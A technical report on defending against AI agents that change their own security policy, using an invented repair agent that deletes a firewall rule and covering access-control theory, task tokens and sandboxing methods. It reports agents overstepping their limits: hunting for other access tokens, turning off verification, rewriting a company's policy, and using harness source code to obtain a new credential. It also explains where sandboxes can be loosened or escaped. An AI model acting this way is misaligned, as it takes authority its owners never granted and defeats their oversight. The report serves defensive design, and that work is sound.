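# Sandboxing and delegation gates as defences against AI agents changing their own security policy

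## Agents, security policies and the two defences

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out with tools. Businesses are starting to consider such agents for administrative work. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists possible uses that include analysing security information and acting on it, and helping to build and deploy software. Agents need credentials for this work, and some credentials let an agent change the rules that limit it. When one of these rules blocks its task, the agent may be able to remove the rule using access that its owner granted, and every access check will pass.

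Two defences address this problem. Sandboxing keeps the rules and their enforcement outside the agent's reach, and a gate on delegation requires a decision before one agent acts on another's request. The terms "authorised" and "security policy" need defining first, because people use them for several different things.

### The agent and its harness

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst on enforcing rules over agents, describes how this works in a loop. At each step the harness gives the model the task and the earlier tool calls with their results, and the model outputs either the next tool call or a decision that the task is complete. Some tools only fetch information, such as the text of an email, while others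 change something, such as a bank balance. The harness supplies the tools and often the credentials, and it may block a call that breaks a rule.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security officers, warns against assuming that the harness confines the agent, because isolation depends on the environment in which the agent runs and on the controls around it. If the harness and the agent's commands run on the same laptop under the same user account, the harness's settings are ordinary files that the commands may be able to change.

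Agents also differ from the programs for which engineers designed most access controls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a traditional policy governs static code. The developer of a single-purpose app can therefore state in advance what the app needs. An agent receives its task in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes. This makes it hard to apply least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its work requires, and convenient to grant a broad credential instead. Booth and colleagues leave open how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment.

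### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is acting, and authorisation determines what that actor may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, separates the two because they fail differently. Proof that a request came from a particular agent does not establish that the agent may take that action for that person or that task.

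Computer systems grant permissions to principals, which are identities belonging to people or software. A service account is a principal for software, and it proves its identity with a credential, such as a key or token. An admin credential lets its holder change permissions or policy.

A credential can permit much more than the agent's task authority, meaning what someone authorised the agent to do on this occasion. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The payment system may well permit both the vendor and the amount, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody authorised the agent to do.

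Part of the gap comes from how organisations divide the work. In the scheme of Surapani and colleagues, an operator (the organisation that deploys the agent) sets the policies and provides the credentials, while a user supplies the task. The operator has to choose a credential before anyone knows what the user will ask for. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, offers terms for what is missing. A grant gives the agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from a user or a reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. The fact that a tool is available to the agent does not count as a grant or an approval.

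### What people call a security policy

At least six different things go by the name of an agent's security policy.

| Kind of policy | What it contains | Does a machine enforce it? | Who can normally edit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions | Text that tells the model what to do and what to avoid | No. The model may or may not follow them | The operator and the user |
| Harness settings | Which tools and commands may run, and which need approval | Yes, the harness does | The user, the project team or the organisation; the harness also writes some entries |
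| Sandbox profile | Which files, processes and network connections the agent's environment may use | Yes, usually the operating system does | Whoever administers the machine |
| Cloud permissions | What each principal may do to each cloud resource | Yes, the cloud provider's access service does | Account administrators, and any principal with permission to change permissions |
| Firewall rules | Which network connections may pass | Yes, the firewall does | Network administrators, and any service account with that permission |
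| Written company policy | What staff and systems ought to do | No, unless someone translates it into one of the machine-enforced kinds | Managers, with legal and security staff |

From here on, "security policy" means only the four kinds that a machine enforces: harness settings, sandbox profiles, cloud permissions and firewall rules. Prompt instructions and company documents cannot stop an action, but they still matter as evidence of what somebody authorised. OpenAI makes the same distinction, using instructions to guide behaviour and independent controls to contain it.

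The last column of the table is less tidy in practice than it looks, as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks five sources of settings, from highest to lowest: the organisation's managed settings, the command line, a personal file for one project, a file the whole project shares, and the user's general file. If two sources give different values for the same setting, the higher one applies. People write most of these settings, but when a user answers a permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code itself adds a standing rule to the personal project file. Software that edits the agent's policy is therefore an ordinary feature here, and the safeguard is that a person's answer triggers the edit.

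*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) discusses sandbox profiles for SELinux, AppArmor and seccomp, which are Linux mechanisms for restricting what a program can do. The profiles that ship with most versions of Linux are either too permissive or too complex to adapt, and operators often disable or bypass them. The paper proposes having AI agents write a suitable profile for each system. That may be sensible, but it would make editing security policy part of an agent's job.

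A flat ban on policy changes would also block legitimate work. According to *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a policy written at the start of a task cannot list every log, network address and diagnostic the task will need. But if the policy can change during the task, material the agent reads can influence the change. The paper describes telling benign updates from malicious ones as the central challenge, and argues that programmed rules alone are unlikely to solve it.

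A security policy needs something to enforce it. Security engineers call the ideal enforcer a reference monitor, a component that checks every access, cannot be tampered with by the programs it checks, and is small enough to verify. The policy needs the same protection as the monitor because, as Tiffany and colleagues write, "an adversary-controlled policy is equivalent to no policy at all".

### Three routes to a policy change

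A policy-modifying action is any action that changes the rules later actions must satisfy. An agent can cause such a change by editing a file, calling an administrative interface, or getting someone else to make it.

An agent can change its own security policy by editing a file if the policy is stored as text that the agent's account can write to, as harness settings often are. The operating system checks whether the account may write to the file, but not whether the file contains the agent's own restrictions.

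Cloud permissions and firewall rules are usually changed through an administrative interface, a service that accepts commands from principals with the right permission. To use it, an agent needs an admin credential or a tool that uses one on its behalf. The agent's change takes the same form as a human administrator's.

An agent with neither kind of access can still try to get the policy changed by asking another agent that has the necessary permission, or by persuading a person to make or approve the change. The requesting agent does not change the policy itself, and the audit log may record only the principal that did.

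### What the two defences should stop

A sandbox is an execution environment whose limits on files, processes and network are enforced from outside it. It should stop an agent from rewriting its security policy or disabling the enforcement, whatever the agent tries inside. The operator can also add a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that attaches credentials to approved requests. With the broker in place, the sandbox should also stop the agent from using an admin credential at will.

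A delegation gate is a check on any task or authority that one agent hands to another. The handover takes effect only if the check passes, and a rule, a model or a person may make that decision. The gate should stop an agent from using a second agent to get a policy change that the first agent's task did not authorise.

### Repair agent R and permissions agent P

This report uses an invented example throughout. A company copies its main database to a storage server every night. One night the backup fails, and an engineer tells a repair agent, R, to fix it. R reads the logs, tests the connection and finds that a firewall rule blocks traffic to the storage server. R's service account has permission to edit firewall rules because the company also uses R to repair network faults.

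R can delete the rule. The firewall will authenticate R's account, find the permission and accept the command, and the backup will run. Whether R should delete it depends on facts the firewall does not check. The rule could be left over from an old test, or the security team could equally have added it last week to stop customer data from leaving the building. The engineer asked for a working backup and did not mention the firewall. R could instead stop and report the block, or ask the network team about the rule.

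All three routes exist in this company. If R's harness has a setting that forbids firewall commands, R might edit the settings file. If no such setting exists, R can call the firewall's administrative interface directly. Suppose the company then removes the firewall permission from R's account. A second agent, P, administers permissions and accepts requests from R. R can ask P to restore the permission, explaining truthfully that it needs it to repair the backup, and P's account is entitled to grant it. A sandbox around R would not prevent this if R must send messages to P to do its normal work.

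### An attacker, a mistake, or an obstacle

R might delete the firewall rule for several reasons. An attacker may have planted text in a log or a support ticket that instructs R to open the connection. This is prompt injection, in which content that the agent reads hijacks its behaviour. R may also make a mistake, such as thinking that the rule is no longer in use. Or R may understand that the rule is in force and remove it because it blocks the backup.

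An agent can remove an obstacle even when no attacker is involved and it has not misunderstood anything. The closest category in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is overeager behaviour, in which the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. Examples from Anthropic's internal incident log include an agent that met an authentication error and began searching for other access tokens, and another that retried a deployment with verification switched off after a preliminary check failed. Anthropic also lists a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, as a cause, but wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time. The line between overeager and misaligned behaviour is not sharp. Tiffany and colleagues cite an agent that they call "misaligned", in quotation marks, although it was serving a benign goal.

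The cause affects which defences can help. A filter that looks for planted instructions may catch the attack on R, but there are none to find when R removes an obstacle on its own initiative. Better documentation of the firewall might prevent the mistake but would not affect the other two cases. A control on the action itself applies whatever the cause. This is why Anthropic's default rules for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model decides whether risky actions may proceed, require that model to block changes to the agent's own permission settings.

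### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use access-control theory to explain why the firewall accepts R's command, but not to estimate how often a real agent would send it. With a formal model, they can prove that no sequence of permitted actions leads to a forbidden state, but the proof holds only where its assumptions do. Such assumptions are easy to overlook. For example, the protection that Tiffany and colleagues offer depends on nothing bypassing the harness and every tool behaving as documented.

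Controlled experiments can measure what particular agents do on particular tasks, and how much a defence changes the result. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluators should also examine which unauthorised effects remained possible. For example, R might leave the firewall closed in a hundred trials even though it could have opened it in every one. Tiffany and colleagues tested for possible effects by assuming a fully hijacked agent and checking whether their policies left it any route to the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks, but only 62–85% on Toolathlon, another set. Neither range estimates how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary use.

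When a person approves or rejects requests, the defence depends on whether they can tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. Studies of human approval can measure this, but only for the people and prompts they cover. What a gate is compared with matters as much as its score. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes attack exercises and a controlled study that tested whether the automatic check is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That is a modest standard for a gate protecting a company's firewall, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

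Vulnerability records document flaws in named products. A record of a flaw that let an agent write its own settings shows that the route existed in certain versions, but usually not whether anyone used it or whether an agent would take it without an attacker's help. Reports from deployed systems are the most direct evidence of the problem. If accurate, they show that an event happened, but they seldom include the number of similar agents that ran without trouble. Their level of detail varies widely, and some are only anecdotes. For example, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported one from the RSAC 2026 security conference about an agent that received a company's security policy and promptly rewrote it.

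## Why a policy change can pass every access check

In access-control theory, permission to change the rules is a permission like any other. When R asks to delete the firewall rule, the firewall checks only whether R may edit rules. R may, so the firewall allows the deletion. Researchers had described this logic by the mid-1970s. Each remedy that engineers have built since then stops some forms of R's edit but also makes some legitimate administration harder.

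### The access matrix and the commands that change it

The standard model of permissions is a table called the access matrix. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, puts subjects in the rows and objects in the columns. Subjects are the users and programs that make requests, and objects are the data, programs and devices that the requests concern. Each cell holds the rights that one subject has over one object. Part of the matrix for R's company might look like this:

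| | Backup logs | Storage server | Firewall rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent R | read | | read, edit |
| Database server | write | (empty while the rule blocks traffic) | |
| Security team | read | | read, edit |

The access model lists R's right to edit the firewall rules in the same table as R's right to read the logs and treats the two rights alike.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) added a precise account of how the matrix changes. Only commands can change it. A command first tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a short sequence of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object.

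In the simplest example, a process that creates a file receives a right called "own" over it. The owner can then use a command called CONFER to give any subject, including itself, the right to read, write or execute the file. CONFER checks only that the caller has the "own" right. Leaving "read" out of an owner's cell therefore does not stop the owner from reading the file.

R's edit fits the same pattern. In similar notation, with invented names, it looks like this:

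```
command UNBLOCK(editor, source, destination, ruleset)
  if edit in (editor, ruleset)
  then enter connect into (source, destination)
end
```

Removing a restriction here means adding a right, so the database server gains "connect" over the storage server. The "if" line is the entire authorisation check. The command takes only subjects and objects as parameters, so R cannot give a reason for the change and the check cannot take one into account.

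### What the check takes into account

Rothstein (2005), in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, a set of lecture slides, writes the access check as a function of subject, object and right. With the credential and the current policy made explicit, it becomes:

check(credential, operation, object, current policy) → allow or deny

The access check does not take the task or its purpose as inputs, so two requests with the same four inputs get the same answer, whatever the reasons behind them. R sends the same request whether it is removing a leftover test rule or reopening a path that the security team closed last week.

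A policy-modifying action has one further effect. If the check allows it, the action changes the fourth input for every later request:

new policy = result of applying the operation to the current policy

On the night of the failed backup, the firewall handles three requests:

| Request | Rules in force | What the firewall looks up | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database server connects to the storage server | Original | Whether traffic between the two may pass | Deny |
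| R deletes the blocking rule | Original | Whether R's account may edit rules | Allow |
| The database server tries again | Edited | Whether traffic between the two may pass | Allow |

The firewall applies its rules correctly all three times. An investigator who reads the log will find a valid credential, a permitted edit and a permitted connection. Nothing in the log conflicts with the engineer's instruction, because no part of the system records what the engineer authorised.

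Some access systems accept more inputs. Surapani and colleagues describe attribute-based access control, which also considers properties of the subject, the object and the circumstances. They also discuss OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access on someone's behalf. An ordinary OAuth permission such as "files.read" does not specify the task's purpose, the relevant documents or who may receive them, but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry such details in a structured form.

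A company could use either method to make the task an input to the check, but it would then need a trustworthy source for the task description. If R writes the description, the firewall is checking R's own account of its task.

### Whether a right can spread

Suppose the company takes the edit right away from R and wants to be sure that R can never get it back. Harrison and colleagues call this kind of question "safety". They say a system leaks a right if, from a given starting matrix, some sequence of commands can enter that right into a cell that did not already hold it. They proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every protection system and every starting matrix, whether a particular right can leak.

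The proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and an "own" right links each subject to the next. A subject's right over itself represents the symbol on its square. The subject for the square the machine is reading also holds a right over itself that represents the machine's current state. For each possible move, a command replaces the rights for the old symbol and state with new ones. When the machine moves past the last square that has a subject, a command creates another subject.

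One chosen right then appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always determine whether that right will leak could also determine whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, and mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can do that.

More restricted systems escape the result, at a price:

- **One change per command.** If every command makes a single change, an algorithm can decide safety. Few real systems qualify, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two changes. Harrison and colleagues also showed that a general method covering all such systems would probably be very slow. Part of their proof assumed that deleting rights plays no role in a leak. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that assumption faulty and supplied a corrected proof.
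- **No new subjects or objects.** Safety is decidable if no command can create anything, but the computation probably takes a time that grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.
- **A fixed, specially designed set of rules.** In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a particular system whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to its size, according to *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter. Minsky and Sandhu later studied what separates such systems from the general case.

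A model built for agents faces the same choice between generality and a guaranteed answer.

The theorem still allows a proof that one particular system is safe, and Harrison and colleagues wrote that it should not discourage people who verify operating systems. R's original edit is an easy case, because anyone can see from the matrix that R can open the connection with one command.

The indirect route through P, the agent that administers permissions, is harder to judge. Harrison and colleagues advise testing the matrix only after removing "reliable" subjects, which could grant the right but which the owner trusts not to. If P stays in the matrix, the right is clearly not safe, because P can restore R's edit right in one step. If P is removed, the right may look safe, but this assumes that P will refuse to grant it. That is a strong assumption for a language model that accepts requests from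 R, especially when R has a truthful and sensible-sounding reason.

Under this definition, a leak counts even if the same command deletes the right immediately afterwards, because data can move in between. R could delete the firewall rule, run the backup and put the rule back. Someone who compared the evening's rules with the morning's would find no difference, although a copy of the customer database had left the building.

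### The reference monitor and its outside authority

Anderson's report considered a malicious user with legitimate access to a shared computer. A barrier around the system does not stop this user, who is already inside it, so the system has to control what each program can reach while it runs. Anderson therefore proposed the reference monitor, which checks each program's requests against a list of what its user may do.

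Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, because its checks are worthless if a user can alter it. The system must always invoke it, because any program that escapes the checks becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standards. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. Anderson judged that GCOS III, an operating system of the time, met none of these requirements. It suspended checks during much of its own work for users, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

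R's edit seems at first to satisfy all three requirements. R does not alter the firewall's software, the firewall checks the edit as it checks everything else, and the firewall's size is irrelevant. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* helps to locate the problem by distinguishing the protection system, which specifies who may do what, from the reference monitor, which enforces that specification. R changes the protection system without altering the reference monitor.

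Self-modification therefore breaks the tamper-proofing requirement if, as Tiffany and colleagues argue, the policy needs the same protection as the monitor. Anderson's wording supports their argument, since he wanted to limit each program to the references authorised "by an external authority" for its user. Once R can edit the rules that limit its work, the authority over R is no longer external. A sandbox is an attempt to restore that separation.

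### Discretionary and mandatory control

The CONFER command is an example of discretionary access control, in which the owner of an object decides who may use it. Under mandatory access control, a central policy sets limits that owners cannot lift. In military classification, the traditional example, the author of a secret document cannot share it with a colleague who lacks clearance. SELinux applies a similar approach to programs on Linux.

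A rule is mandatory only for subjects that cannot change it. The firewall rule is mandatory for the database server, which cannot remove it, but discretionary for R because R can. Mandatory control would therefore stop R only if the company also kept R away from every account that administers the central policy. This may be difficult if the company bought R to do administrative work.

### The confused deputy

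Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a program that did damage without anyone breaking an access rule. The program was a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run. It belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in a file in the system directory, so it gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

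Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. It had Tymshare's permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging output, but it used Tymshare's permission to write the debugging output. He also points out that the code for writing the output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when Tymshare later gave the compiler permission for the statistics.

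R's position is similar. The company gave R access to the firewall so it could repair network faults, and an engineer has now asked it to repair a backup. If R deletes the rule, it uses authority it was given for the first job to finish the second. The comparison fits P even better, because P would be using its own authority to carry out R's request. Surapani and colleagues extend the idea to prompt injection, in which text from an outsider causes the agent to act with its user's authority.

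Unlike the compiler, which wrote to the file the user named, R chooses its own target after working out what is blocking it. A company can look for dangerous inputs to a compiler, but R could target the firewall even when its log and instruction contain nothing malicious.

Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to state which of its two authorities it was using. Hardy writes that some applications soon needed more than two. He preferred capabilities, references that both identify an object and authorise its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. It could not then accidentally use the statistics file's capability when writing the debugging output.

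R would then receive a capability for the backup system along with the task, but none for the firewall. It could no longer fix the firewall on a night when a faulty rule really was the problem, unless someone gave it another capability.

### Classical remedies applied to R

Separation of duties divides a sensitive operation so that no single principal can complete it. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that a developer asks to repair faulty software. The agent can read the code, test its repair and submit it for review, but it is not authorised for this task to merge the repair into the main code. R could likewise have permission to propose a firewall change but not to apply it. This arrangement depends on the second party's judgment, and a second agent that reads the same log might reach the same conclusion as R.

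Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, uses a different rule. Its administrators define roles, which are lists of permissions, and create bindings, which assign roles to users or software. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, users generally cannot create a role with more rights than they already have. *Getting Into A Bind with Kubernetes* (raesene, 2021) explains that users also normally cannot assign a role that carries rights they lack. In access matrix terms, a command that grants a right also tests whether the grantor holds it.

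The rule has exceptions. The "escalate" permission lets its holder create more powerful roles, and "bind" lets its holder assign them. "Impersonate" lets its holder act as another user and gain that user's rights. The Kubernetes guidance also warns against adding anyone to the system:masters group, whose members bypass all of these checks, even after their role bindings are removed. Anyone who relies on the rule therefore has to find out which principals have an exception.

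These exceptions exist because, without one, P could grant the firewall permission only if P also held it. The company would have to either give P, its permissions agent, every right that P might hand out, or exempt P from the rule. Both options make P a more attractive target.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, offers permission ceilings. An administrator can attach a permissions boundary to an identity. The boundary grants nothing by itself, but it sets the most that the identity's own policies can grant. An organisation can also set service control policies, which limit every identity in the accounts they cover, including those accounts' administrators. For permissions that come from an identity's own policies, the result is roughly:

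effective permissions = granted permissions ∩ permissions boundary ∩ organisation policy

The symbol ∩ means that an action must appear in all three sets. An explicit denial in any of them overrides the rest. However, a grant attached to a resource, such as a storage folder, can in some cases bypass the permissions boundary, and service control policies do not limit the organisation's management account. The permissions boundary also limits an identity only if that identity cannot remove it. If R's account may delete its own boundary, the boundary only adds one step before R can reach the firewall.

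The remedies have quite different effects on R:

| Remedy | Does it stop R from deleting the rule? | Does it stop R from regaining the permission through P? | Cost to legitimate administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability for the backup task only | Yes | Only if P cannot issue a wider capability | Someone must choose the capability before anyone knows the cause of the fault |
| Separation of duties | Yes, unless the second party agrees | Only if P's grants also need a second party | The backup may have to wait until morning |
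| Kubernetes' rule on granting rights | No, because R already has the permission | Only if P lacks the permission and has no exception | Permission administrators need very broad rights or an exception |
| An AWS ceiling that excludes firewall edits | Yes, if R cannot change the ceiling | Yes, if P cannot change it either | R cannot repair genuine firewall faults |

The ceiling restricts R the most, but it applies only to R's own account. R could still ask P or a network agent to delete the rule, so a ceiling does not replace a check on delegation.

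A narrower ceiling might block less of R's useful work. The company could let R edit ordinary firewall rules but not those the security team has marked as protected. The team would then have to mark its rules consistently, and R must not be able to remove the marks. For a company that wants R to keep repairing network faults, this is probably better than a total ban.

### A credential compared with task authority

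OpenAI's August 2026 guide states the underlying distinction in one line: "A runtime credential is not task authority". A runtime credential only identifies the running agent and gives it access to systems, so a request should pass two tests:

permitted = the access check allows it, and it falls within the task authority

The guide suggests enforcing the second condition with a task token. When someone assigns work to an agent, the system creates a token tied to that person and to the running agent. The token records the permitted purpose and scope. The agent's software exchanges it for short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action. If the work turns out to need more access, the agent should pause and request a decision.

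Under this scheme, R would receive a token for repairing the backup. It could exchange the token for access to the backup logs, but the service that issues credentials would not give R one for editing the firewall. That would stop R before it reached the firewall, so it would not matter that the firewall has no information about tasks.

The guide also proposes that companies work out each agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. With its original account, R's maximum completed effect includes opening every connection the firewall blocks. With the task token, it is limited to changes within the backup system. The company can make this comparison without predicting what R is likely to do.

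Translating a request into a token is the hard part. "Fix the backup" does not list the permitted operations, and Surapani and colleagues consider binding such a request to an enforceable permission an unsolved problem. A token that is too narrow repeatedly blocks R, while one that covers "anything needed to restore the backup" allows the firewall edit again. OpenAI's document, which is guidance from a company that sells agents, does not report how well the scheme works.

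Even when credentials are short-lived, stopping a task may not cancel a token that another service has already received, as OpenAI notes, and cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way. An engineer who notices R's mistake may have to both stop the task and cancel the credential.

Zhou and Zhang add that information may influence a decision without granting any authority, which matters when an agent discovers something during its work. The log that identifies the firewall as the cause of the failure is good evidence of what would make the backup run, but it does not authorise R to remove the rule. They also observe that permission for one route to a goal does not necessarily cover another. A successful backup therefore does not show that R stayed within its authority.

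### Ordinary over-privilege or a broken assumption

One view is that this problem is not new and that the solution is to give R fewer permissions. R has a permission it does not need for backups, and security engineers have warned against excessive permissions for decades. A contractor with the same account could delete the same rule. Hardy's compiler passed every check long before anyone built a language model, and Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that none of the individual principles in their review is new.

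The opposing view is that agents undermine identity systems' assumption that a valid credential plus authorised access leads to a safe outcome. VentureBeat draws this conclusion from a talk at the RSAC 2026 security conference, where George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, described an agent that rewrote a company's security policy. VentureBeat writes that every identity check passed. This is probably the same anecdote that SiliconANGLE reported. Matt Caulfield of Cisco told VentureBeat that companies should control each action an agent takes, as well as its access to systems.

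The anecdote is weak support for that conclusion. According to the article, the agent lacked the permissions to fix a problem, so it removed the restriction. If every check passed, the agent must have had permission to change its own permissions, which is a familiar and serious form of over-privilege. Most of the people quoted also work for companies that sell security products, and Cisco was one of five vendors to launch a system for managing agent identities at the conference. Access systems did not guarantee safe outcomes even before AI agents, as Tymshare discovered.

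A better argument for the second view is that a valid credential never proved that an action was appropriate, but fixed code and human judgement used to make up for this. A conventional service account runs a stable program, as Surapani and colleagues note, so if a backup script contained no firewall commands, it mattered little that its account could edit the firewall. Employees often have broad permissions too, but OpenAI expects an employee to recognise an unusual commitment and refer it to someone else. An agent does not follow a fixed program or reliably show an employee's judgement, so it may use a permission that had gone unused for years.

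R can delete the rule because it is over-privileged. Excess permissions are an old problem, but the change from fixed programs to agents has made them more dangerous. Reducing permissions is still the obvious place to start. If R only ever repaired backups, the company could take away its firewall access without losing anything.

But this company also uses R to repair network faults. Tomorrow an engineer might ask it to clear out old firewall rules, and deleting this one could be right. The credential, the operation, the object and the current policy would all be the same as tonight. No adjustment to R's standing permissions can allow the deletion tomorrow and forbid it tonight, because only the task is different. The company has to issue separate credentials for the two jobs, or require a decision before R's requests reach the firewall.

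## How a sandbox separates an agent from its policy

The company could put some of R's restrictions back under an outside authority by running R's commands in a sandbox. This works well for restrictions stored on R's own machine, but it does much less to protect the firewall, which is a separate system that R reaches over the network with a valid credential.

### What enforces the limits

Programs open files, start other programs and use the network by making system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox either restricts which system calls succeed or changes which software handles them. The table lists four common methods, roughly from weakest to strongest.

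| Method | What enforces the limit | What the company must trust |
|---|---|---|
| File and system-call restrictions, such as Landlock and seccomp | The machine's own Linux kernel | The whole kernel, and the rules written for this program |
| Container | The same kernel, which gives each container its own view of files, processes and the network | The whole kernel, and the software that sets up containers |
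| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | An ordinary program that answers system calls in the kernel's place | That program, and the few kernel functions it still uses |
| MicroVM, such as Firecracker | The processor's virtualisation features and a small program that manages the virtual machine | The processor, the host's virtualisation code and the managing program |

### Landlock and seccomp

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process give up access it would otherwise have. The process names the kinds of action to restrict, such as writing to files, and lists the exceptions. The kernel then denies every other action of those kinds. A process can add restrictions later but can never remove one, and every process it starts inherits them (Salaün 2026, *Landlock*). If several sets of rules apply, an action can go ahead only if all of them allow it.

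R's harness could therefore start each of R's commands under a rule that allows writing only to the backup folder. Neither the command nor any script it launched could then write to the harness's settings file.

However, the restriction lasts only as long as the process. If the harness reads its Landlock rules from a file that R can edit, R could loosen the rules for later commands, though not for those already running. The file that defines the sandbox therefore has to be outside the area where the sandbox allows writing.

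Landlock's network rules cover ports, which are numbered channels on a machine, and do not distinguish one machine from another. If the storage server and the firewall's administrative interface use the same port number, Landlock cannot let R connect to one but not the other.

Older kernels also support fewer of Landlock's restrictions. Salaün recommends that programs apply whichever ones the running kernel supports, which is sensible for software that must work on many machines. A company that depends on a particular restriction should instead refuse to start the agent if the kernel does not support it.

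Seccomp filters system calls. The filter can check which call a program is making and the values passed with it, but it cannot read the program's memory. A program opens a file by passing the memory address of the file's name, so a seccomp filter can block the opening of files in general but cannot single out R's settings file. Seccomp has this restriction because the program might otherwise change the name in memory after the filter checks it and before the file is opened.

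Seccomp filters also pass to child processes, and if several apply, the kernel uses the most restrictive result. System-call filtering is meant to reduce the kernel code that a program can reach, but the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that it "isn't a sandbox". Developers combine it with other tools such as Landlock.

Both mechanisms share a weakness, because the restricted program calls the same kernel that enforces its limits. The developers of gVisor, a competing approach, point out that a flaw in any permitted system call may let the program take over the host. They add that a filter has to suit each program, which is difficult if the program needs a very broad system call. The Linux kernel is also far larger than the operating system that Anderson considered too big to verify.

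### Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

A container packages a program with its own files and gives it a separate view of the machine. A process inside may be unable to see the host's other processes or most of the host's files. A company can therefore give R a complete set of tools without exposing the host's settings. But all the containers on a machine use the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can still break the separation.

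gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and contains its own version of Linux's functions. If a sandboxed process asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks in its own table and answers without consulting the host. Some requests do require the host's help, and the Sentry then makes a limited set of system calls of its own. It never passes the original call through.

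The Sentry runs under seccomp and other kernel restrictions. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which according to gVisor share no code. gVisor does not protect against attacks that exploit the processor's behaviour, or against a flaw in the container software that causes it to start a container without gVisor.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) describes how KVM, a component of Linux, uses features of Intel and AMD processors to run the virtual machine's code directly on the processor. That code reaches the host only through a narrow set of events that the host's software handles.

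AWS developed Firecracker, a stripped-down version of this arrangement known as a microVM. AWS lists the microVM's devices as a network connection, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. Leaving out other devices reduces the host code that a program inside can attack. A wrapper called the jailer also confines the Firecracker process before the microVM starts, according to *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of a paper on the system.

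A microVM may not always be safer than a user-space kernel. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, but gVisor's *Security Model* argues that virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a system more secure. The risk depends largely on how much host code the virtual machine can reach, and the code that imitates hardware devices can be more complicated than a system call. The developers are defending their own product, but their point is reasonable. Supporting only a few devices, as Firecracker does, is one way to address it.

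These differences matter most if an agent, or an attacker steering it, can exploit flaws in the kernel. R has not needed to exploit anything so far. If R only tries to edit its settings file in the ordinary way, a correct Landlock rule will stop it as surely as a microVM would.

### Where the harness runs

A strong sandbox is of little use if the agent's policy is inside it. The harness often holds that policy, so it matters where the harness runs. There are three common places to run it.

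In the simplest arrangement, the harness and the agent's commands run on the same machine under the same account. Microsoft first built Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, in roughly this way, with the harness, tools, credentials and model-written code all on one machine. Microsoft says this layout came from coding assistants. A person is usually watching a coding assistant, but there may be no one watching an agent that responds to faults at night.

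With this layout, a check inside the harness can inspect a command before it runs, but the command can also read, change or stop the check. Microsoft concluded that adding better checks to the same process would not have solved the problem.

Making the harness's files read-only would have helped only partly, because an agent can sometimes undermine a control just by reading its code. In an early test, Microsoft's agent read the harness's source code and used what it learned to obtain a new credential for itself.

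The harness can also run on the same machine but outside the sandbox, which then confines only the commands the harness runs for the model. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does this on a user's computer. The commands cannot alter the harness if the sandbox has the right file rules, although the commands and the harness still depend on the same kernel.

The strongest separation puts the harness on a different machine from the code the model writes. That code can then damage its own environment without damaging the software that supervises it. Defence then focuses on the connection between the two machines, because the harness still has to read whatever the sandbox sends back.

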